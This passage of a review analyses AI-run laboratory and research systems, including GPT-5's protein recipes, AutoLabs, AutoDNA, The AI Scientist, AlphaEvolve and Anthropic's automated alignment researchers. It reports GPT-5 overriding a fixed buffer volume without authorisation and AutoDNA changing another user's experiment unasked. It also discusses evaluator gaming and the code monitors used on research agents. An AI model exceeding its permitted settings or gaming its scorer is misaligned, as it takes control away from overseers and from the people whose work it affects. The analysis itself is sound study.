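| Altered stock solutions | Staff, after GPT-5 noted the spread | Staff | New means, though minor |
| New plasmid, improved extract | Staff | Staff | New means |
| Internet, computer, analysis software | Staff | Staff | New means |
| Preprint and fuller data | Staff | Staff | None, only information |

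GPT-5 produced no new laboratory procedures because it never arranged the robots' operations. Smith and colleagues chose this setup so that the model would work on biology instead of debugging robot programs.

The added reagents are the most important case because GPT-5 influenced which actions were available to it. It couldn't obtain reagents itself, so its answer, a request, became a new means only when people placed an order. OpenAI's *Accelerating biological research in the wet lab*, about an earlier project with GPT-5, describes a similar arrangement, in which some proposed reactions had to wait for later rounds.

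People clearly controlled these additions, but it is less clear how carefully they did so. The only criterion that Smith and colleagues report for a new reagent is that it was commercially available. That was reasonable for glucose and guanine, but it would be a poor rule in a laboratory where two ordinary products can combine to form a dangerous one.

With internet access and a computer, GPT-5 could run its own code and visit websites, but in the laboratory it could still only send plate designs to the robots. The new tools also introduced a new kind of mistake. In one design, GPT-5's code divided by a million instead of a thousand when converting units, leaving glucose and ribose as the only added reagents in every well. The design still passed schema validation, but no protein formed and the plate was wasted.

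On another plate, GPT-5 went beyond what people had meant to allow. According to Smith and colleagues, it tried to override the fixed volume of basic buffer to make room for more reagents, and the wells received more than 20 microlitres. In Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*, Joy Jiao of OpenAI describes what is probably the same plate. She says the model had just received new reagents, tried to fit in as many as possible, and set the amount of water to a negative number. Overfilling the wells was only a new setting, but nobody had authorised it. It got through because the schema had no rule against it, and the team later added one.

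The two accounts differ on when people noticed the problem. Smith and colleagues list the plate among the flaws they discovered after running it, whereas Scientific American reports that Ginkgo's technicians saw the problem beforehand and ran the plate anyway. If the technicians saw it first, they authorised the larger volume; otherwise, the only safeguard was that slightly overfilling a well does no harm.

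### What the recipes achieved

The cheapest recipe cost $422 per gram, about 40% less than the benchmark's $698, and its titre was 27% higher. Both results come from the 2-millilitre tubes that people ran by hand. In the 384-well plates that the robots used, the same recipe produced only 0.29 grams per litre, compared with an estimated 0.25 for the benchmark. Another recipe cost slightly more ($430) but reached 0.72 grams per litre in those plates, although its measurements varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.38.

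Jewett told *Nature* that the result was "broadly similar" to his own group's recipe, as Buntz (2026), in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*, reports. The ingredients bear him out. Apart from the extract and DNA, these are the main differences, in millimoles per litre:

| Ingredient | Benchmark | Cheapest GPT-5 recipe |
|---|---|---|
| HEPES (a buffer) | 75 | 45 |
| Ribose (a sugar) | 50 | 77.4 |
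| AMP | 3 | 0.6 |
| CMP | 2.15 | 0.4 |
| UMP | 2.15 | 0.4 |
| GMP | 2.15 | 0 |
| Guanine | 0 | 0.2 |

AMP, CMP, UMP and GMP are nucleoside monophosphates, which the extract can convert into the building blocks of RNA. Guanine, which replaces GMP, is the only ingredient in GPT-5's cheapest recipe that the benchmark lacks. Olsen and colleagues had already found that guanine and ribose could replace GMP. So GPT-5 improved on the benchmark mostly by changing the proportions of the ingredients.

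However, GPT-5 had suggested monophosphates, phosphate and ribose before it received the preprint or had internet access. Buntz calls this some of the strongest evidence that the model did more than search through settings. The suggestions show that GPT-5 could identify what was missing from its list. But Olsen and colleagues' comparison of older recipes includes several that used monophosphates and one that used ribose, so GPT-5 may have known about them from its training.

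Olsen and colleagues also concluded that adding and removing ingredients, instead of adjusting a fixed set, had been key to finding their recipe. They needed only 1,231 recipes and about 175 hours of laboratory work, while the GPT-5 campaign used 24 times as many to improve on their result.

### How much of the saving came from GPT-5?

The largest improvement came in Step 3, when the team added better DNA, better extract, new tools, fuller data and the preprint all at once. OpenAI's announcement emphasises the computer, the web browser and the papers. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* points out that the better materials make it hard to tell exactly what caused the gains. Ginkgo's co-founder Reshma Shetty likewise told Buntz that the big improvement came only after the team had supplied all of these together.

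Multiplying cost per gram by titre gives the approximate cost of a litre of each mixture.

| | Benchmark | Cheapest GPT-5 recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Reagents, per litre | $143 | $79 |
| Extract and DNA, per litre | $1,533 | $1,204 |
| Total, per litre | $1,676 | $1,283 |
| Titre, grams per litre | 2.4 | 3.04 |
| Cost per gram | $698 | $422 |

Most of the saving per litre comes from using less extract (25% of the mixture instead of 30%) and less DNA. Ginkgo's standard protocol gave every reaction the same amount of both, so GPT-5's choice of reagents didn't directly produce this part of the saving. If a litre had still needed $1,533 worth of extract and DNA, the cost would have been about $530 per gram, a reduction of 24% instead of 40%. GPT-5 may deserve some credit for the difference, because a better mixture of reagents may have kept the titre high with less extract, but the published results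 can't show whether it did.

The comparison also sets Ginkgo's measurements against figures that another group published from its own laboratory, using its own extract. Smith and colleagues used the same unit prices as Olsen and colleagues, which makes the costs comparable, but not the titres. Oxygen alone can have an effect of this size. With pure oxygen in a small bioreactor, the benchmark recipe produced 3.7 grams per litre, which would be about $453 per gram at the same ingredient cost.

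(In Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-5 autonomously ran 36,000 protein synthesis experiments*, a figure of $55 per gram for the benchmark appears near the $422. The $55 is an early figure for reagents alone, and the comparable figure for GPT-5's recipe is $26.)

Several control experiments would separate the model's contribution from everyone else's:

- Make the benchmark recipe and GPT-5's best recipe side by side, each with the old and the new extract and plasmid. This would be cheap, and it would show how much of the gain belongs to the recipe.
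- Give a Bayesian optimiser the same reagents and the same number of plates. If it did as well, GPT-5's designs would have no special advantage, though its reagent requests still might.
- Let an experienced biochemist choose 20 additional reagents, and compare them with GPT-5's.
- Run Step 3 with the preprint but no computer, and with the computer but no preprint.
- Shuffle the results before returning them, as Gupta and colleagues did with other agents. If GPT-5's next designs were no worse, it was not learning from the experiments.

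Each comparison of whole campaigns would need several runs, because four identical copies of SAMPLE took very different amounts of time to find good enzymes. OpenAI and Ginkgo report only one campaign.

Some of GPT-5's explanations need similar controls. In Step 5, the median titre was 0.253 grams per litre for recipes with spermidine, a cheap additive, and 0.131 for those without. But GPT-5 also chose the other ingredients, so the recipes with spermidine may have been better in other ways. The two cheapest recipes contain no spermidine. Smith and colleagues call the model's explanations plausible but say they need further experiments.

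### Replies and replications

Smith and colleagues tried one of the best recipes on 12 other proteins. A standard test showed six of them, and a test for a tag attached to each protein detected nine. The benchmark has a stronger record. Olsen and colleagues used it to make more than 20 proteins, and three laboratories that prepared their own materials got titres within about 9% of one another.

No independent laboratory appears to have repeated the GPT-5 campaign or published a test of its recipes. In June, Yellowstone Public Radio's *Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to run lab experiments* (2026) noted that the paper had not been peer reviewed. All its authors are current or former employees of the two companies, which also paid for the work. Ginkgo also sells the robots and the reagent mixture. Ginkgo Bioworks' *CFPS Economy kit* advertises over 40% more protein per dollar than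 the company's own standard kit.

Jewett, the best-placed outside expert, told *Scientific American* that the work was "a pretty big deal", but told *Nature* that it was hard to know how much his group's published work had helped GPT-5. A direct contest might help to answer that. The Information's *Inside the Drama Behind a Biology Contest* reports that Ginkgo's chief executive, Jason Kelly, spent months planning one between a top scientist and OpenAI's latest models. The contest would be informative only if both sides worked with the same extract, DNA and reagents, and could ask for more on the same terms.

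## Turning a plan into instructions and running it on machines

GPT-5 chose what went into Ginkgo's wells, but people had written the protocols the robots followed. Some other systems write the protocols too. They have to translate a scientific aim into a protocol, the protocol into code for particular devices, and the code into physical movement.

*AutoLabs* (Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues, 2026) describes a test experiment that shows how much work a short request can involve. A chemist wants to know how the amount of ammonia affects a reaction. The chemist specifies one reactant, eight possible partners for it and three concentrations of ammonia, and asks for two copies of each sample, heated overnight at 60 °C.

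The protocol needs 8 × 3 × 2 = 48 vials. Each holds up to four ingredients, so there are up to 192 amounts to calculate. The protocol also needs steps that the request leaves out, such as stirring the vials and cooling them afterwards. The code then has to assign each amount to a vial in units that the robot accepts, use only available equipment, and replace "overnight" with a specific duration. Even if the code is correct, a sample may foam or a nozzle may clog when the robot runs it.

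### Coscientist and ChemCrow

Two systems from 2023 showed that a language model could do much of the work of translating a plan into machine instructions. According to Panapitiya and colleagues, one of them, Coscientist, used GPT-4 to break a synthesis goal into smaller tasks, look up the hardware documentation, and send commands to cloud laboratories and liquid handlers.

Its main chemical demonstration was a pair of textbook reactions that join carbon atoms, the Suzuki and Sonogashira couplings. The model chose reagents from a plate of stock solutions, calculated the volumes and wrote the code for the liquid handler. People supplied the stock solutions and carried plates between machines. The model first used the wrong function name for the device that heats and shakes the plate, then consulted the documentation and corrected the code.

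ChemCrow gave GPT-4 a set of 18 expert-designed chemistry tools for tasks such as looking up molecules and planning syntheses. It made an insect repellent and three known catalysts on IBM's robotic platform. The model supplied the procedure, and IBM's software turned it into machine actions and reported problems, such as too little solvent, for the model to fix. Experts disagree about whether ChemCrow controlled hardware, perhaps because it started the physical work but other software did most of the translation into machine commands.

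Chemists already knew the reactions in these demonstrations, but using a language model to write the instructions was new. Zhu and Cai list both systems as controlled physical experiments. Such experiments can show that something is feasible with particular equipment, but they provide much less evidence about repeated unattended work, rare hazards or other instruments.

### AutoLabs: errors in amounts and missing steps

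AutoLabs programs a workstation called Big Kahuna, which mixes, heats, stirs and filters samples. According to AZoM, working out how to run an experiment on it can take weeks, because the work requires both a scientist who knows the chemistry and an engineer who knows the robot.

In Panapitiya and colleagues' system, a supervisor agent talks to the user and delegates to five other agents. These clarify the request, calculate amounts, arrange the vials, choose processing steps such as heating, and write the final list of steps. Another agent checks the list. The steps have a fixed format, and most of them add a chemical, set a parameter or transfer material between vials. A conventional program then uses fixed rules to convert the steps into the robot's file, because language models can make mistakes in long hardware files.

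The team tested 20 configurations on five experiments, ten times each, and compared the results with procedures that people had written. One measure was the F1 score,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is the share of generated steps that are also in the expert's procedure, and R is the share of the expert's steps that the system included. Suppose the expert wrote 17 steps and the system wrote 18, of which 15 match. Then P is 0.83, R is 0.88 and F1 is 0.86, close to the 0.87 that the best configuration averaged.

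A procedure that scores 0.86 can be good or useless. The three extra steps might only add the water in several portions, which wastes time but does no harm. But if the two missing steps are the heating and the stirring, the reaction may fail. AutoLabs both added harmless steps and left out essential ones.

GPT-4o, the weaker of the two models in the study, also made mistakes with amounts. In one experiment, each vial should contain 500 microlitres of liquid with up to 1% ethylene carbonate, which the robot dispenses from a 1% stock solution. A vial at 0.4% needs 2 microlitres of pure ethylene carbonate, or 200 microlitres of stock. GPT-4o treated the stock as pure, and dispensing only 2 microlitres of it would make the mixture a hundred times too weak.

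Configurations that used o3-mini, a model trained for multi-step reasoning, usually got this right. Using o3-mini for all the agents reduced the error in amounts by 83% compared with a single GPT-4o agent. Both models were old by the time the paper appeared in June 2026, so current models may do better.

Calculation tools helped in some experiments but introduced errors in others. In the ammonia experiment, the agent asked a tool for the concentration of "ammonia" instead of "28% ammonia". This gave it the wrong figure, so the vial's contents would be wrong even if the tool's arithmetic was correct.

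Vague requests caused many of the omissions. About 22% of the procedures for the ammonia experiment contained no waiting time, although the request said "overnight". About half the procedures left out a necessary cooling step when the request didn't mention it, but almost none omitted it when another request specified cooling to 25 °C.

### How well do checks catch the mistakes?

AutoLabs checks its own work in two ways. In guided checks, the model answers specific questions, such as whether each addition has its own step. These checks mainly improved the steps. In unguided checks, the model looks for any mistake and can revise the procedure up to five times. This reduced errors in amounts by more than half in most configurations, but often added unnecessary portions of water. The checker is also a language model, so its conclusion that no errors remain is not independent evidence.

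People did not reliably catch AutoLabs' mistakes. Three data scientists and software engineers answered its questions about the experiments but did not correct its errors. With their answers, the procedures for the simple and moderately difficult experiments were less accurate than with an automatic reply telling the system to use its best judgment. A systems engineer who knew Big Kahuna well improved most of the results but overlooked missing stirring commands, caps on the wrong plate and an unnecessary delay. R&D World reports that the delay disabled a timed experiment.

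This matters for deciding who authorised an action. The engineer accepted the procedure only because they hadn't noticed the extra delay. Human approval is better evidence of permission when the reviewer can see exactly what differs from the request.

AutoLabs' agents receive the equipment's limits as written instructions, with no formal validation schema to enforce them. The GPT-5 campaign used such a schema for its plates, and The Decoder reports fundamental design flaws in only two of 480 plates. But GPT-5 had a much easier translation task, since it only filled in volumes.

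Claims of success also need care. Panapitiya told AZoM that AutoLabs translated the experiments successfully in every instance. According to R&D World, the robot's software loaded every file for the first four experiments and had occasional problems with the fifth, but the robot fully executed only two of the five. Even when a file loads, the robot may be unable to finish the experiment, or may finish it with the wrong chemicals.

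ProtoPilot, another multi-agent system, covers more biology and more than one type of device. It was tested on 294 tasks built from 98 reference protocols in synthetic and molecular biology. Overall, 89.5% of its translations from protocol to code passed checks for the devices. On Opentrons robots, its pass rate was 88%, compared with 32% for an existing tool, OpenTrons-AI. Some of the experiments were also run physically, and DNA sequencing confirmed the products. ProtoPilot then used the laboratory results to correct a DNA assembly procedure. It updates a library of skills as it works, so what it learns in one task can affect the next.

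### AutoDNA's six agents

AutoDNA, the system from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, starts from a request in ordinary language and can go all the way to a finished experiment. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering*, the preprint that preceded the *Nature* paper, divide the work among six agents:

| Agent | Job |
|---|---|
| Experiment Planner | Designs the procedure and decides whether to improve it |
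| Literature Researcher | Finds relevant methods in papers |
| Reagent Manager | Checks which reagents are in stock |
| Hypothesis Proposer | Suggests why a result was poor |
| Program Developer | Turns the procedure into code |
| Hardware Executor and Validator | Schedules the machines, runs the code and checks the results |

The translation into code depends on what the team calls atomic services, each a single instrument operation described in ordinary language. A thermal cycler, which heats and cools small tubes, has one service for setting the temperature and another for starting the reaction. The Program Developer writes these descriptions itself from the technical documentation. IT之家's *上海交大构建 AI 原生科学实验室 AutoDNA 装置* adds that the services hide differences between instrument models, so an agent can request heating without knowing each manufacturer's commands.

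Wu and colleagues found that without the services, the Program Developer wrote general commands such as "incubate", which no machine could run, but with them it wrote working code for the arm, the pipettes, the thermal cycler and the fluorometer, which measures how brightly a sample glows. The services are AutoDNA's action space, and an agent can arrange them in any order.

### The capped tubes

The experiment in this comparison tested samples for a particular DNA sequence by copying it at a constant 39 °C. A user asked for a brightness reading every five minutes and said which readings should count as positive. The planner wrote three steps: mix the reagents, incubate the tubes and measure the light.

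None of these steps included capping the tubes. When the Program Developer turned them into code, it added a command for the robotic arm to cap the tubes before heating. This was sensible because liquid evaporates from open tubes. The agent also detected that its code didn't transfer the reagents, and it added the missing step. Without it, the instruments would have heated and measured empty wells.

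The arm was already permitted to cap tubes, but capping them at this point in the experiment created a new procedure. The user's request for a test arguably covered this step, since the user would probably expect a technician to close the tubes. But nobody had specifically asked for it, and a reviewer who read only the three-step plan would not have known about it.

An agent that plans freely can combine old operations into new interventions. People may allow capping with storage in mind and heating with open tubes in mind, but an agent that can do both can also heat a closed tube. This is harmless for a DNA test at 39 °C, but if the mixture gives off gas, as vinegar and baking soda do, the pressure could burst the tube.

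A rule against heating a tube immediately after sealing it would not apply to either case, because the arm moves the tubes between those steps. Banning the heating of sealed tubes altogether would block a useful step. A workable rule has to depend on what is in the tube and how hot it will get.

Wu and colleagues take the capping as a sign that the language model recognised an unstated requirement. That is plausible, though closing tubes is a common step in laboratory protocols, and the model may have just repeated the pattern. The robot's results for eight samples agreed with manual tests, but the team didn't compare capped tubes with open ones, so we can't tell how much the caps helped. AutoLabs had instructions to cap volatile solvents but still repeatedly left caps out. One good inference therefore doesn't show that an agent will reliably add the steps people forget.

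### Changing a procedure during the work

AutoDNA can also revise a procedure after seeing the results. Wu and colleagues asked it to improve enzymatic DNA synthesis, in which an enzyme adds one letter to a DNA strand at a time. The yield per letter is the share of strands that correctly gain the next letter. The agents tried these changes in order:

| Change | Yield per letter |
|---|---|
| Wash with lysis buffer | 93.00% |
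| Wash with a different buffer | 93.98% |
| Add Tween-20, a detergent-like substance | 94.20% |
| Add more cobalt chloride, which helps the enzyme | 96.23% |
| Use more enzyme and more DNA building blocks | 98.01% |
| Shorten the reaction | 97.79% |

Small differences in yield matter because the losses multiply with each letter. At 93% per letter, only 56% (0.93⁸) of eight-letter strands would be complete, compared with 85% at 98% per letter. The shorter reaction saved time but lowered the yield, so the planner stopped there.

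Changing a concentration or a time counts as a new setting, whereas adding Tween-20 counts as a new procedure if the laboratory already had it. GPT-5 could request reagents that weren't on its list but couldn't use them directly, while AutoDNA's agents could use anything that the Reagent Manager found in stock. Whoever restocks a laboratory like AutoDNA's therefore determines which reagents its agents can use.

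Wu and colleagues suggest that this freedom could reveal improvements that experts overlook. The final yield was comparable to the best published result from manual optimisation, but this is weak evidence for their suggestion because experts also adjust buffers, enzyme concentrations and reaction times.

Unavailable equipment can also prompt a change. In a test with three users, one experiment needed a heater that another experiment was using, so the agents rewrote the code to heat the samples in a free thermal cycler. Rescheduling reduced the total time from 473 to 304 minutes. The substitution was reasonable for constant heating, but nobody asked the user whose experiment it changed. Instruments that heat at different speeds may be interchangeable for some reactions but not others.

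### A week of physical operations

AutoDNA's longest demonstration stored the sentence "Intelligence is the ability to adapt to change" in DNA and read it back. People often attribute the sentence to Stephen Hawking, but Freedom Bunker's *China’s New ‘AutoDNA’ AI Lab Needs Humans For Just Two Chores* (2026) calls this a misattribution.

1. The planner designed a code that spread the sentence over 78 strands of eight letters each. In every strand, four letters gave its position, three held data and one helped to detect or correct errors.
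2. The robots synthesised the strands with the enzymatic procedure from the earlier experiment, which the team had saved in the system's knowledge base.
3. A refrigerator stored the DNA.
4. The agents planned how to prepare the strands for sequencing, and the machines carried this out and read the letters.
5. The planner decoded the letters and recovered the sentence exactly.

In the preprint's run, this took 162.9 hours and 9,365 operations on 25 instruments, and Wu and colleagues say that people only replenished reagents. According to 中村, the *Nature* version describes a larger run of 11,382 operations over about eight days. That run had 14 hardware errors, six of which required human intervention.

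That is one error in about 813 operations, so about 99.9% of operations succeeded. A long run needs a much higher success rate. If each operation succeeds with probability p and any failure ends the run, the chance of completing n operations is pⁿ. At this error rate, the chance of completing all 11,382 would be less than one in a million. Even if the machines recovered from the other eight errors on their own, as the count suggests, six serious errors per run would leave only about a 1 in 400 chance of finishing without help.

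So a person had to step in about once every 32 hours. This is very good for such a complicated sequence, and it would let a small staff look after a lot of equipment, but people cannot yet leave the laboratory unattended for a week.

Some physical errors don't stop the machines. In the synthesis experiment, about 2.35% of letters were missing, even though every command may have run as planned. Wu and colleagues think the main cause was clumping among the magnetic beads that hold the strands. The stored sentence could still be read because the storage method can tolerate some errors, but a drug or a diagnostic test might not.

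### What a common device interface changes

AutoDNA's atomic services work in one laboratory. Connecting instruments elsewhere can take specialists weeks or months, because each device tends to have its own programming interface. In August 2026, Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, released a research preview of the Model Hardware Standard, which it began developing with the Janelia Research Campus in the US. The standard is meant to cut that time to hours or minutes.

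Each device gets a driver, which is software that translates simple commands into the device's own language. A "read" command might get the temperature, and a "write" command might set it. Users can also describe details the code doesn't include, such as the weight of a robot arm. The driver combines this information into a reference file that lists what the device can measure, what an agent may adjust and which safety limits the driver enforces. The standard works with any company's language model.

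A shared interface saves work because people don't have to connect every agent to every device separately. Connecting 5 agent systems to 20 devices separately could require 5 × 20 = 100 pieces of software, which a shared interface reduces to 5 + 20 = 25.

Early users report practical benefits. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon used to control their equipment from three incompatible computers; with the standard, they ran one type of drug-dose experiment about three times faster. At the quantum-computing company QuEra, an agent developed a controller that returns a laser to its required frequency without human help 99.3% of the time. Anthropic selected and published these examples, so they are better evidence of what the standard can do than of how often it fails.

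In another test, Claude repeatedly adjusted a laser and watched the beam through a camera until it had worked out how to align the laser. It then wrote a fixed program to do the alignment. noze's *Model Hardware Standard* notes that agents in four published pilots also wrote scripts that now run without them. People can read and test such a script before they rely on it, but they can't check the exploration that produced it in advance, because the agent explores by moving the real equipment.

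*Artificial intelligence and automation in enzyme engineering* describes an enzyme-engineering laboratory that also uses a shared interface. Its agents read the state of the instruments and control them through the Model Context Protocol, a general standard for connecting language models to tools. After three rounds, the agents had found an enzyme that made 37% fewer sequencing errors than a commercial one.

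Connecting devices also increases the number of possible procedures far more than the number of operations. Twelve operations in eight steps gave about 430 million procedures. Connecting a second machine with another twelve operations raises this to 24⁸, or about 110 billion, which is 256 times as many. More than 99% of these procedures use both machines. Each manufacturer may have tested its own machine's operations carefully, but probably not these combinations.

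Safety limits on individual devices solve only part of this problem. A heater's driver can block temperatures above 95 °C, but it can't prevent the heating of a sealed tube of something that gives off gas unless it has information about the lid and the contents, which may come from other machines. Zhu and Cai similarly note that protocols in general can make tools work together without making their use safe. Anthropic says it is still developing safety evaluations with its partners before making the standard open source.

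The standard also doesn't give a language model a laboratory technician's experience. When protein samples foamed at the biotechnology company Genentech, Claude treated the resulting errors as software bugs. Researchers had to guide it to recognise that the problem needed a physical correction. An agent that makes this mistake may keep rewriting correct code while the samples spoil.

Under the classification of novelty, a newly connected instrument is a new means, and people normally add it on purpose. But the standard also lets agents and devices find each other over a network. If a laboratory doesn't restrict which devices an agent can find, someone who connects a centrifuge for a colleague's project could unintentionally make it available to an agent that is in the middle of an experiment.

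## Running experiments that are software

A recipe for green dye does nothing until software turns it into commands and a robot arm follows them, and people can add a check at either step. When the answer is a program, there may be no such steps, because the usual way to find out whether a program works is to run it. The program then acts on the computer as soon as the system tests it.

Suppose someone asks a system for a faster way to sort a long list. The system writes a program, a computer runs it, and a second program times it and checks whether the list is in order. The sorting program is an answer because the system may return it as its result. Running the program is an intervention, even if it sorts the list wrongly.

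A software experiment may also be able to alter the tools that measure it, whereas a drop of dye can't alter the camera that photographs it or the clock that times the run. The experiment, the time limit and the scoring program may all be files on the same disk, and a program that can write to one of them may be able to write to the others, depending on the permissions people set.

### The AI Scientist, phase by phase

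The AI Scientist does research on machine learning, where nearly every experiment is a program. The Tokyo company Sakana AI and university researchers built it, releasing a first version in 2024 and a second in 2025. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes both. The first version modifies a working program that people supply, such as one that trains a small language model on Shakespeare. The second writes its own starting program.

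In the first phase, a user names an area of machine learning, and the system builds an archive of research ideas, each with a title, a reason for pursuing it and a plan. It searches a database of published papers and drops any idea that looks too similar to existing work.

The second phase runs the experiments. In the 2025 version it has four stages:

1. Get a basic version of the experiment to run.
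2. Tune its settings, such as how fast the model learns, until the results are stable on at least two datasets.
3. Carry out the main research plan until the computing budget runs out.
4. Remove or change parts one at a time to see which of them matter. Researchers call these ablation studies.

Within each stage, the system searches a tree of attempts. For each attempt, a language model writes a plan and a program, which the computer runs immediately. If the program crashes, the system stores the error message and marks the attempt as faulty. Otherwise, the system graphs the results, and a model that can read images checks the graphs for problems such as missing labels.

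The system then chooses several attempts to continue from. With a fixed probability, it takes a faulty one and tries to repair it. Otherwise, it takes a working one that a language model has rated as promising and tries to improve it. The new attempts run in parallel for up to an hour each, and the best attempt from one stage becomes the starting point for the next.

In one run, the system looked for a way to stop neural networks from learning shortcuts. It built a set of handwritten digits in which colour indicated the digit, so a network could learn the colour and ignore the shape. It then tested whether slowing part of the learning would help. In later attempts, it fixed a crash, added photographs of faces and rebalanced the data so that every combination of colour and digit appeared.

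A Bayesian optimiser also chooses which experiment to run next, but it uses a formula that anyone can recalculate. Here a language model makes the choice based on the measurements, how training went and the quality of the graphs. This can work for experiments that have no single score, but it is much harder to check why the system followed one branch and not another.

People authorise The AI Scientist's topic, computing budget and general arrangement, but nobody approves the individual programs. It can also download public datasets from the website Hugging Face, whereas SAMPLE, the protein laboratory, was limited to 34 gene fragments. People gave The AI Scientist this access at the start, so it isn't a new means, but they authorised a whole category of data without seeing its contents.

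In the third phase, the system fills in a conference paper template using its notes and graphs, and searches the literature up to 20 times for work to cite. The 2025 version typically takes several to more than 15 hours to go from idea to paper.

The fourth phase is an automated review. A language model writes five reviews of the paper, and another call to the model combines them into a decision to accept or reject. Lu and colleagues tested this reviewer on papers that had gone through a real conference. As a human baseline they used an earlier experiment in which two committees judged the same submissions. The main measure is

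balanced accuracy = 1 − (a + b)/2

where a is the share of rejected papers that the reviewer would accept, and b is the share of accepted papers that it would reject.

| | Human committees | Automated reviewer, papers to 2024 | Automated reviewer, 2025 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly accepts (a) | 17% | 45% | 52% |
| Wrongly rejects (b) | 52% | 17% | 17% |
| Balanced accuracy | 66% | 69% | 66% |

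The automated reviewer matches human performance on average, as Sakana AI concludes, but its errors are nearly the opposite of those human committees make. The human committees rejected many papers that their counterparts accepted, while the automated reviewer accepts about half of the papers that the conference rejected. This difference matters for a system that can produce papers cheaply. If 10 of every 100 papers deserved acceptance, the automated reviewer would pass about 8 of them and 47 of the other 90, compared with about 5 and 15 for the human committees.

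Lu and colleagues also used this reviewer to show that the papers improve with newer models and with more computing time. A lenient reviewer can still rank papers in roughly the right order, so the trend may well be real. But human reviewers have judged only a few of the papers.

### Three papers at a workshop

Human reviewers judged three of the papers in 2025, at a workshop on negative and unexpected results at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The organisers had agreed to the experiment, and reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from an AI but not which ones. One of the three papers scored 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, averaging 6.33, above the average acceptance threshold, while the other two fell short. The organisers said they would very probably have accepted the top-scoring paper, but the team had decided beforehand to withdraw any successful paper.

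The workshop accepted 70% of its submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. At the workshop's rate, three ordinary submissions would have about a 97% chance (1 − 0.3³) of at least one acceptance, and about two would be accepted on average. One success in three therefore shows that the system can reach the workshop's standard, but not that it usually does. Lu and colleagues judged that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference.

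People also did a lot of selecting, as Yamada, Lange and colleagues describe in *THE AI SCIENTIST-v2*. The system first produced about 20 ideas, then about 20 more after the team changed the instructions to encourage more practical topics. The team chose three of these ideas, ran the whole process several times for each, and picked the best manuscript from each set of runs. They didn't edit the text, code or figures.

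Yamada and colleagues compare this selection to a professor deciding which students' work is ready to submit. The comparison is fair, but a professor who selects well contributes to the result. Lu and colleagues report that one selection criterion was whether the code correctly implemented the idea, and they list incorrect implementation among the system's failures. The published result therefore combines the system's writing with a human check on one of its known weaknesses. Yamada and colleagues acknowledge that they wanted to know whether the system could produce at least one acceptable paper, not how often it does.

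The successful paper tested a way of training networks to handle new combinations of familiar parts, such as longer sums, and found that it didn't help. When the team examined the code, they found that about 57% of the test data overlapped with the training data, a serious flaw in a study of whether networks can handle new examples. One caption also misdescribed its graph, and another figure contradicted the text. The two reviews that the team published mention none of these problems, and one of the reviewers chose a confidence level meaning that they may not have understood central parts of the paper.

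Other stated weaknesses include naive ideas, shallow methods and inaccurate citations. Most of the models involved date from 2025 or earlier, so a system built on current ones would probably do better. The quality of these systems' scientific reasoning belongs with interpretation, but it also matters here because a program can run without errors and still be the wrong experiment.

### AlphaEvolve: a fixed evaluator

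AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, also writes and runs programs, but people decide in advance what counts as success. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, the user supplies a description of the problem, a simple first program, and a function that scores programs. AlphaEvolve can't modify the scoring function.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), which applies AlphaEvolve to mathematics, describes the search as a kind of evolution. The system keeps a population of programs, and a language model rewrites parts of some of the better ones, guided by the user's advice. The evaluator scores the new programs, and the better ones become the parents of the next round. In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), where the task was to speed up calculations on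 encrypted data, only high-ranking programs that also gave correct results went back into the population. The system also keeps some variety in the population so that one early success doesn't dominate the search.

The AI Scientist can change its question, its measurements and its assessment of the results, while AlphaEvolve can change only the program. AlphaEvolve is therefore less of a scientist in King's sense, but its claims are easier to check because anyone with the evaluator can rerun the winning program.

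A fixed evaluator still has two limitations. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* notes that the search can get stuck in unproductive loops, where the score creeps up by chance without real progress. The evaluator may also omit a requirement that people took for granted. Suppose people want a short delivery route through 30 towns, but the evaluator measures only the route's length. A program can then get the best score by returning a route that visits no towns, without altering the evaluator.

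The winning program may also be used outside the experiment. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025), a survey of scientific agents, lists data-centre scheduling and circuit design among AlphaEvolve's applications. A deployed scheduling program determines how real machines are used, so, like a production run on PoLARIS, it may need separate approval.

### Agents that research alignment

In 2026, Anthropic ran larger tests of automated research. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) asks whether language models could speed up alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. Its agents looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, and Anthropic reports that they outperformed human researchers.

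The August study covered more problems. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents built from Claude Opus 4.8 ten failures to reduce in small open models. These included deception, social bias, following instructions hidden in a document, and sycophancy, in which a model gives in to a user's mistaken belief. The agents worked on one failure at a time.

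1. Four agents surveyed the literature and wrote a shared summary.
2. Five research agents then worked in parallel. Each read the summary and the others' results, chose a training method and described it in a short paper, which it couldn't change after seeing the results.
3. Another copy of Claude read the code and rejected it if it used test data or copied behaviour from a stronger model. A further monitor checked that the paper matched the code. Any edit to the code required new approval.
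4. The approved program trained the small model for about half an hour.
5. A separate evaluator scored the trained model and posted the result.

The cycle continued for up to 48 hours. For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

where 1 is a perfect score. A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half of the gap. The evaluator combined three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies the values together and takes the root. Closing 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third gives an ordinary average of 60% but a geometric mean of zero, so a method couldn't succeed by neglecting one benchmark.

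The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, according to Anthropic's summary. For all ten failures, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times the size. These results are much better evidence than the original benchmark scores alone, because a method that merely exploited the known benchmarks would probably have failed on the unseen ones.

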